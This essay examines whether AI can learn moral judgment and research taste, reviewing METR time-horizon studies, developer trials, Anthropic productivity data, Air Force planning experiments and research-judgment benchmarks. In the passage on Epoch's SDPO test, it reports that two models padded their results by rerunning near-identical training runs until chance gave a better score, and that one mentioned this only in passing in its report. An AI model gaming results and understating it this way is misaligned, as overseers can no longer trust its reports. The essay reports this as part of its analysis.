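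Other views hold that what is valuable depends on what we would endorse if we were well informed and had thought about it carefully. These views seem more promising for getting feedback. Bentham's Bulldog argues that moral truth would then be easier for AI to find, because facts about what we would care about in other circumstances are verifiable. The ministry could ask a model to predict what a hundred randomly chosen citizens would say about vaccine priorities after two days of evidence and discussion, and then hold the meeting to see whether the model was right.

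Each meeting would also take 200 person-days, so a thousand would take 200,000. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by comparison, learned from about 5.3 million scored attempts. A thousand meetings might still be enough to audit a judge that takes less time. The larger difficulty is that two days of discussion falls far short of ideal reflection, and people who reflected for fifty years could reach entirely different conclusions. Somebody also has to decide how long people should ideally reflect, whom they should talk to, and which arguments they should hear first. If different conditions lead to different answers, choosing the conditions is a value judgment too. And as Bentham's Bulldog points out, we can't check whether morality comes down to what we would endorse.

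Carlsmith adds that the method of reflection may itself be peculiar to us. He thinks of philosophy as a way of extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to that case. We might still want a particular way because it is in some sense "ours", without being able to say what our way is. He concludes that teaching an AI to do ethics may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

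If Carlsmith is right, the way humans extend their concepts is a fact about human psychology, so there is something to study and get right. But there is also less reason to hope that philosophical ability will come with general intelligence. All intelligent beings might converge on the same mathematics, because wrong mathematics gets them into trouble, but nothing similar would push them towards our way of thinking about pigs. Carlsmith expects that a sufficiently advanced AI would know how humans would extend their ethics. He worries more about whether it would be disposed to reason that way itself. He also allows that different people may have different methods, in which case someone has to decide whose method the AI should learn.

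His main example of a concept that matters here is manipulation. Advanced AI will probably be able to influence people in new ways, and it will have to apply our concept of manipulation to cases we can't follow. Someone who took part in a manipulative conversation is a very poor judge of whether it was manipulative, even though they are the obvious person to ask.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a culture. If they are right, feedback is easiest to get, because the ministry can learn its own society's standards by asking people and watching what they do. But this feedback helps least with disagreements between groups, where people most want help. If the rural districts and the capital have different standards, the ministry can learn exactly what each group thinks and still have no answer that is right for both. Relativism also implies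 that if an AI persuades a whole society to adopt its view, the view becomes true for that society. A training process that rewarded such an AI for being right would therefore also reward it for being persuasive.

There might also be no correct way to do philosophy. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested this and compared it to the absence of "right preferences". Dai thought it was definitely possible and wished more people would study it.

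### Learning from experience and regret

The same commenter thought Dai had overlooked a source of feedback. They argued that good philosophy needs regular contact with reality, because humans are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without it. They said they had learned more, including about their own values, from building a company, raising money, arguing with people in person, and making friends and enemies than they could have from reading and thinking in the same time. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had succeeded that way before. The commenter replied that the burden of proof lay on anyone who hoped to make progress without feedback, but didn't name a philosophical question that such experience had settled.

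The commenter still seems right that people learn something about their values by living with the results. Someone who wanted to be a surgeon for ten years, became one and hates it has learned something he could not have learned by reflecting at eighteen. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill uses this kind of experience as a test, arguing that if almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, that one is more desirable.

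Mill's test works best when the experience doesn't change the judge's preferences, but the biggest decisions often change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul uses the example of having a first child. People can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and it may change what they care about most. A mother who says she is glad she had a child may be judging by preferences she acquired by becoming a mother. If she had stayed childless, she might have been just as glad of that. Since either choice might seem right to the person who made it, someone who is still deciding can't use these judgments to choose between them.

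Elizabeth Harman (2009) makes a related point about "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. In a case Derek Parfit made famous, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. She will probably love the child and be unable to wish that the child had never existed, but that doesn't mean she was wise to have a baby at fourteen. When a decision creates the attachment that keeps someone from regretting it, the lack of regret is weak evidence that the decision was good.

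Regret is even weaker evidence about what we owe to others, because the person who decides may not be the one who suffers. A minister who sends the vaccine to remote villages last may never regret it. Villagers who survive will complain, and this kind of feedback has probably corrected more bad policies than ministers' consciences have. But it reaches the minister only if the villagers can make themselves heard, and animals and future generations can't complain at all.

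An AI model might not have experiences to learn from. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that a system which can't feel pain also can't see why pain is bad, and replies that a model trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions. If that isn't enough, they say, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. A model can also read what thousands of people wrote about careers, marriages and wars they came to regret, while a single person gets to try perhaps three careers. These accounts are a biased sample, since people who are content or ashamed may write less and some people died before they could write one. But a model could correct for some of that bias by comparing the accounts with surveys that followed the same people for decades.

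## How much has AI sped up work whose goal is already set?

Execution is easier to measure than judgment, but published estimates of AI's effect on it range from a 19 percent slowdown to a 400-fold speed-up. This is partly because researchers measure different things. A benchmark measures how hard a task a model can do, while a timed trial measures how long people take with and without AI. Neither measures how much more an organisation gets done. For example, if a health ministry spends two days of a 42-day vaccination round planning routes, software that plans them in a second shortens the round by less than 5 percent.

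### What AI agents can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of ability in software work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers find it by fitting a logistic curve, which looks roughly like this:

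p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, roughly tripling each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

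The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same tenfold increase in horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

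A long horizon is not yet a speed-up. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but somebody has to deal with the failures. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and the person spends c hours instructing the agent and checking its work, then does the task by hand if the agent failed. The person's speed-up is

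T / (c + (1 − p)T)

For a ten-hour task with p = 0.5 and c = 1, the speedup is 10/6, or about 1.7. Even if instructing and checking took no time, it would be only 2. Trying again helps if the failures are random, but many aren't. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also need little background knowledge and can be scored by a program. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam's figures imply that the horizon at OpenAI was about 12 minutes.

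But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. On the curve above with b = 1, a model that completes 80 percent of 12-minute tasks would complete only about 21 percent of three-hour tasks. So length seems to explain fewer of the failures in real work than it does on a benchmark. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of them were, an agent would have to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Success also depends on the type of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

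Some of the fastest improvement has come on a task whose results can be checked almost perfectly. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold speedup applies to the program, not to the work of Anthropic's staff. Favaro and Clark warn that its size depends on how much room for improvement the original program had.

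### The same work with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The result was a useful warning against inferring time savings from benchmarks, but it describes the tools of early 2025.

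METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less. They therefore worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast as they did without AI, respectively. Both confidence intervals include zero change.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than it measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to four hours each and the other two to half an hour each. The real speed-up is 50/33, or about 1.5. If the developer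 keeps the last two out of the trial, METR will measure 40/32, or 1.25.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure the speedup.

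### What AI companies get done

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. People also request more code when it takes less work to produce. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on them. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning how much the results are worth to the worker, the team or its leaders.

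Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concludes from the extra code that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's study of developers had already shown how unreliable such estimates can be, and METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and going to meetings, four times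 as fast.

An outside measurement of what the company delivers would be better evidence than either lines of code or self-reports. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to make one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

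Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI cautions that AI may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

A doubling may sound modest next to an eightfold increase in code, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument starts from a simple model in which the rate of discovery depends equally on researchers' labour L and the computing power E available for experiments:

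rate of discovery ∝ √(L · E)

If E stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since companies also train on more computing power each year. If each source had supplied half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double, because ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2. Cotra puts the required labour speed-up at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because the easiest ideas get used up first. Anthropic staff now informally report about twelve.

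The tenfold figure is only as reliable as the model's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. In the same model, if AI made every researcher four times as productive, discovery would only double, and overall progress would rise by half. Staff who report a fourfold gain could therefore be right even if the company's models improved only 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but that the company expects overall progress to rise less than those measures. At Anthropic, human review of all the new code has already become a bottleneck.

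### Planning in the US Air Force

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, which compared AI planning tools with human staff. A commander had already set the goal, and planners had to allocate scarce aircraft and supplies within limits of time, fuel and distance, a task similar to the ministry's route planning.

In the second experiment, tools that developers had built in two weeks matched weapons to targets in under ten seconds. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) reports that the tools generated 30 times as many options as the human teams, with about the same accuracy. The 400-fold figure comes from a general's account of the same experiment, in which people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes (one every 320 seconds) and the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds (one every 0.8 seconds). But Breaking Defense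 (2025) reports that not all of the AI's plans would have worked.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third experiment, in which plan quality improved. The tools wrote their plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the human plans. If both sides wrote the same number of plans, the tool produced viable ones about 40 times as fast.

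Some of that advantage may come from the comparison the Air Force chose. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, and Air Force training doesn't usually cover the scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The simulation couldn't fully handle weather, so organisers added closed airfields and delays by hand. One participating officer called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point. A delivery company that already plans its routes with software would also gain less than staff who had been planning without it.

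Even a fair comparison would measure only planning time. A commander still has to choose one of the plans, and the aircraft take as long as before to reach their targets.

### Analysis

Analysis is easiest to score when the answer is already known. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Favaro and Clark report that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

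Anthropic describes a case in which AI saved time on a real problem. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of the company's training jobs began to crash. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Each test gave Claude clear feedback, because the job either crashed or it didn't. But this is a single success that the company chose to report, so it doesn't show how much time AI saves on a typical investigation.

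Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents put in ten times as many hours, so part of their advantage came from how much work they could do in parallel. The result did not carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic deploys, so the company gained much less than the jump from 23 to 97 percent suggests.

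## Is AI's judgment about what to pursue improving more slowly?

In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, people chose the problem, as they usually still do. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A METR assessment of four leading AI companies, cited in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

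Perhaps AI has poor instrumental judgment, or perhaps companies are slow to hand over high-stakes decisions. Testing AI's judgment could help settle this, but a test needs a standard for good decisions. Researchers have used project outcomes, expert preferences, citation counts, and the final scores of experiments. The answer depends a lot on which standard they choose.

### Choosing the next step in a project

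Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off track before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, proposed the better step 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

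Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's researchers. Suppose two equally good advisers each suggest a good step 70 percent of the time and a poor one 30 percent of the time, independently, and a judge splits ties evenly. If we look only at moments when the first adviser suggested a poor step, the second wins outright 70 percent of the time and takes half of the ties, for a total of 85 percent, whereas when the first suggested a good step, the second can only tie or lose, and wins 35 percent.

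To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic ran the same test on another 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models won only about 20 percent of those. The 64 percent might be compatible with equal judgment, because real detours probably happen at difficult moments, when an equally good adviser would often go wrong too. The 20 percent is harder to reconcile with equal judgment, unless Anthropic happened to pick exceptionally good moves.

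The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, since both models were given the same selection of moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage could easily be off by eight points. The judge also knew only where the researcher's choice had led, because nobody tried out the models' suggestions.

### Picking the better proposal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in that field scored them from 1 to 5. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another written for the same question, other researchers shared that preference 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

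The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68 percent for the revised preferences that a researcher was strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues also required the scores to differ by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on 77 percent of them. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

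AI models did much worse when they had to identify which proposal the researchers preferred. Their accuracy ranged from about 41 percent, which is statistically no different from guessing, to 60 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Because there were so few pairs, the margin of error is around ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly better than chance.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 percent of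 the time.

However, nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right. Kanke describes earlier studies in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, point out that most tests of research judgment are retrospective. One of their examples is TastyBench, in which models rank 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models. The correct ranking is based on how quickly each paper gathered citations over its first fifteen months. A model sees the core ideas of two papers at a time and picks one, and these choices are combined into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's whole introduction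 and methods, which often give away something about the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the correct one.

No humans took the TastyBench test, so it can't show that the models were worse than people. Predicting citations from a short summary may be nearly impossible. Citations also favour practical improvements that many other researchers can use. The models in the test are now about a year old.

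Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) do compare AI with human researchers in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely these matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26 percent of the human level at choosing which literature to cite, and 18 percent at matching ideas. They picked the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. This measures how well AI anticipates a field, which is not quite the same as judgment, because a model would get no credit for a brilliant idea that no researcher published in 2026.

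### Designing experiments when the problem is fixed

The results look very different in TasteVal, where somebody else has already chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist manipulation. The model acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results and designs the next one. Every model gets the same coding agent, so none can do better just by being a better programmer.

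Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The standard of success is a measured score on test data that the researcher never sees. For the human comparison, 24 experts did the tasks with the same coding agent and the same time limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed:

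m = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here *s* is the lower of their two final scores, and C is the computing time each needed to reach it. Whoever finished with the lower score counts as having used the whole 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like needing about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

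The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But models that find a good solution sooner don't necessarily find a better one. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores, they found that models' scores relative to the expert had doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. None contained a structural component that didn't already exist in the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent combined existing components, 20 percent tuned a known recipe and 8 percent modified something. So the lack of inventions doesn't distinguish AI from these experts. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

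The best experts did have better habits than Fable 5.1 in one respect. They first measured how much scores varied at random between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

### Why TasteVal and TASTE disagree

The results of TasteVal and TASTE don't differ simply because TasteVal tested newer models, since Claude Opus 5 was tested on both. It had a multiplier of 1.12 on four of the TasteVal tasks, about level with the best experts, but was close to chance on TASTE.

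One reason is that a model in TasteVal gets feedback as it works. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so a model whose first idea scores badly can try another. In TASTE, a model has to judge ideas without running anything. TasteVal therefore measures both how well a model learns from experiments and how well it predicts which ones are worth running.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback matters by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to be sure of either drop. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

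Opus 5, the newer model, was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with a score and about 9.5 times as efficient without one. If judgment improved only where there is a score to guide it, Opus 5 should have lost most of its lead without one. The result is some evidence against the view that judgment improves more slowly when feedback is poor, but it is limited because, when the score was removed, the models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often found public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. A researcher can't do this if nobody knows what a good result would look like.

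The two benchmarks also have different standards of success. In TasteVal, an unusual experiment scores highly if it works, whereas in TASTE, a model that recognises the promise of an unusual proposal loses points if the researchers didn't like it. TASTE also partly measures judgment about which problems matter, which TasteVal doesn't measure at all. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that if this judgment is improving more slowly, their results overstate progress in research taste as a whole.

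### Finding something worth testing

Kanke's test gives AI more freedom than TasteVal and still checks its choices against experimental results. Six models read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments at a time. They predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

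The auditors and a separate check for novelty found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas than at producing them. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. The study had no human comparison. The auditors were also AI models, so they may share blind spots with the models they assessed.

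*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, which gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either AI to know about it. Fable 5 made no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 percent after Epoch accounted for the slowness of its method and excluded gains from repeated runs.

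Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report. People would have to check everything such an agent reported, which would slow research.

The test may be a little unfair to AI. Epoch already knew that SDPO was a success, and plenty of human teams given 3,000 hours of chip time to beat a strong method would also fail. The test also doesn't isolate judgment. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still couldn't match its results. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. That could be a failure of execution or of judgment about when to give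 up.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Kanke cites this work as a sign that agents are weak at judging when evidence is sufficient. Two case studies are a very small sample, but the graders knew the problems well, having already spent months on them.

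### Is judgment on the same curve?

Anthropic thinks research taste "might be just another AI capability" that models fail at for a time and then get good at, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. It reports that every capability it can measure has so far followed this pattern, including less tangible ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. But it also admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose problems.

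This argument is weakened by covering only what the company "can measure." If AI's judgment about which problems matter were improving more slowly, the company's data might not show it. The shortage of benchmarks for hard-to-verify tasks similarly weakens the evidence for verifier's law.

On the other hand, a crude measure can hide progress. In 2026 a researcher asked twelve models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a published AI safety experiment. In the experiment, two AI debaters argue about which digit an image shows. One of them is lying, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six in total. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three attempts succeeded, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the researcher had also listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1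 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent.

Pass/fail scoring can hide large improvements. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with probability *q*, it meets them all with probability *q*¹⁴. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the success rate only from almost zero to 4 percent, but raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.95 increases it to 49 percent.

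The same thing could be happening with research taste. People who ask an AI for ideas and throw them all away won't notice if the ideas are getting less bad. But the researcher could list 14 requirements because someone had already done the experiment and published how it worked. No such list exists for deciding which experiment the field should do next, so we can't tell whether models are close to being good at it or have hardly started.

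The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect the general curve to flatten. OpenAI's reasoning models improve with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning before they answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a gain that takes 100 times as much computing power for reasoning takes 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Companies could make such large increases in reinforcement learning while they were starting from very little, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Most further gains from this method would then have to come from longer reasoning.

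This would probably hurt judgment more than execution, because longer reasoning is most useful when a model can check its work as it goes. Baig and colleagues gave several models more time to think about the proposals in TASTE, and only Fable 5 improved in both versions of the test. In TasteVal, making Opus 5 think much more between experiments raised its efficiency by an estimated 38 percent, though the confidence interval includes zero. If Ord is right about training, and if extra thinking does little for judgment without feedback, judgment might level off at a lower point.

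Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that companies have probably become much more efficient at it since the models Ord studied. It also notes that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it previously couldn't do with any amount of reasoning. The rapid improvement on TasteVal since December 2025 fits this reply better than it fits an early plateau, at least for designing experiments.

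Nobody has yet measured execution and research taste on a common scale. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the TasteVal multiplier every 3.0, but one is a length of task and the other a ratio of computing times, so this doesn't mean that judgment is improving faster. Even within TasteVal, the doubling time is 3.0 months when measured by efficiency and 14.6 when measured by final scores. The evidence about AI's current abilities is better. AI matches or beats experts at choosing experiments when somebody has set the problem and a score comes back quickly. It does much worse at coming up with new methods or predicting which proposals experts will prefer, and the data on those tasks are too sparse to show a trend.

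### From research taste to value judgment

Even the hardest of these tests concern instrumental judgment, which can eventually be checked against results, and developers can train models on past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected pairs of research ideas that had already been scored on public leaderboards and used them to train a small model to pick the higher-scoring idea. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that the leading companies haven't yet trained their models specifically to design experiments. If so, research taste could improve quickly once they do.

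In the same way, a health ministry could train a model on past vaccination campaigns to judge when a pilot is worthwhile, but not whether nurses should be vaccinated first. If AI developed excellent research taste, that would show that it can learn from slow and noisy feedback, but not whether it can learn without any feedback. It would still be encouraging, because some of the skills involved, such as noticing a weak argument, are also useful in ethics.

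Of these tests, TASTE is the closest to a test of value judgment, because its answer key consists of what people think. Baig and colleagues got a usable key by excluding cases in which researchers were unsure or saw little difference between the proposals. Building a moral benchmark that way would risk excluding the question about the nurses and most others on which a minister would want help.

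## How good are AI systems at moral judgment, and can progress be measured?

Anyone who writes a moral test has to decide what counts as a good answer, and for questions like the one about the nurses there is no answer key. Researchers have used five yardsticks instead:

- agreement with a majority: the model gives the answer that most people give;
- agreement with experts: it gives the answer that ethicists or trained annotators give;
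- consistency: its answers fit with one another and with the reasons it offers;
- quality of argument: its reasoning meets criteria that specialists have written, whatever it concludes;
- readers' approval: people who read the answer find it useful or well argued.

A model can do well on any of these and still judge badly. Suppose a language model were trained in Athens in the fourth century BC, when most free citizens accepted slavery, and then asked a hundred moral questions, ten of them about slavery. If it defended slavery, it could agree with the majority on all hundred, while an abolitionist model that agreed with the majority about everything else would score 90. Asking the experts wouldn't help much, since Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. The model that defended slavery could also be perfectly consistent, and free citizens would probably find its advice sensible.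 Criteria for good argument might work better, because a requirement to consider everyone affected would count against a defence of slavery that ignored the slaves. But the Athenians who wrote the criteria might not have thought that slaves' interests mattered.

### Matching other people's verdicts

Agreement with a majority is easy to measure, but the result depends on the statistic. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's averages but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. This is possible because a correlation ignores scale. If people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1 and a model rates them −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is perfect, although the model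 exaggerates both the good act and the bad one. The OpenAI models tended to exaggerate in this way, rating good actions as better than people did and bad ones as worse.

Experts disagree on moral questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early system that learned medical ethics from one professional ethicist's verdicts. It couldn't learn from two trainers who contradicted each other, so at best it could predict the verdicts of the ethicist who trained it.

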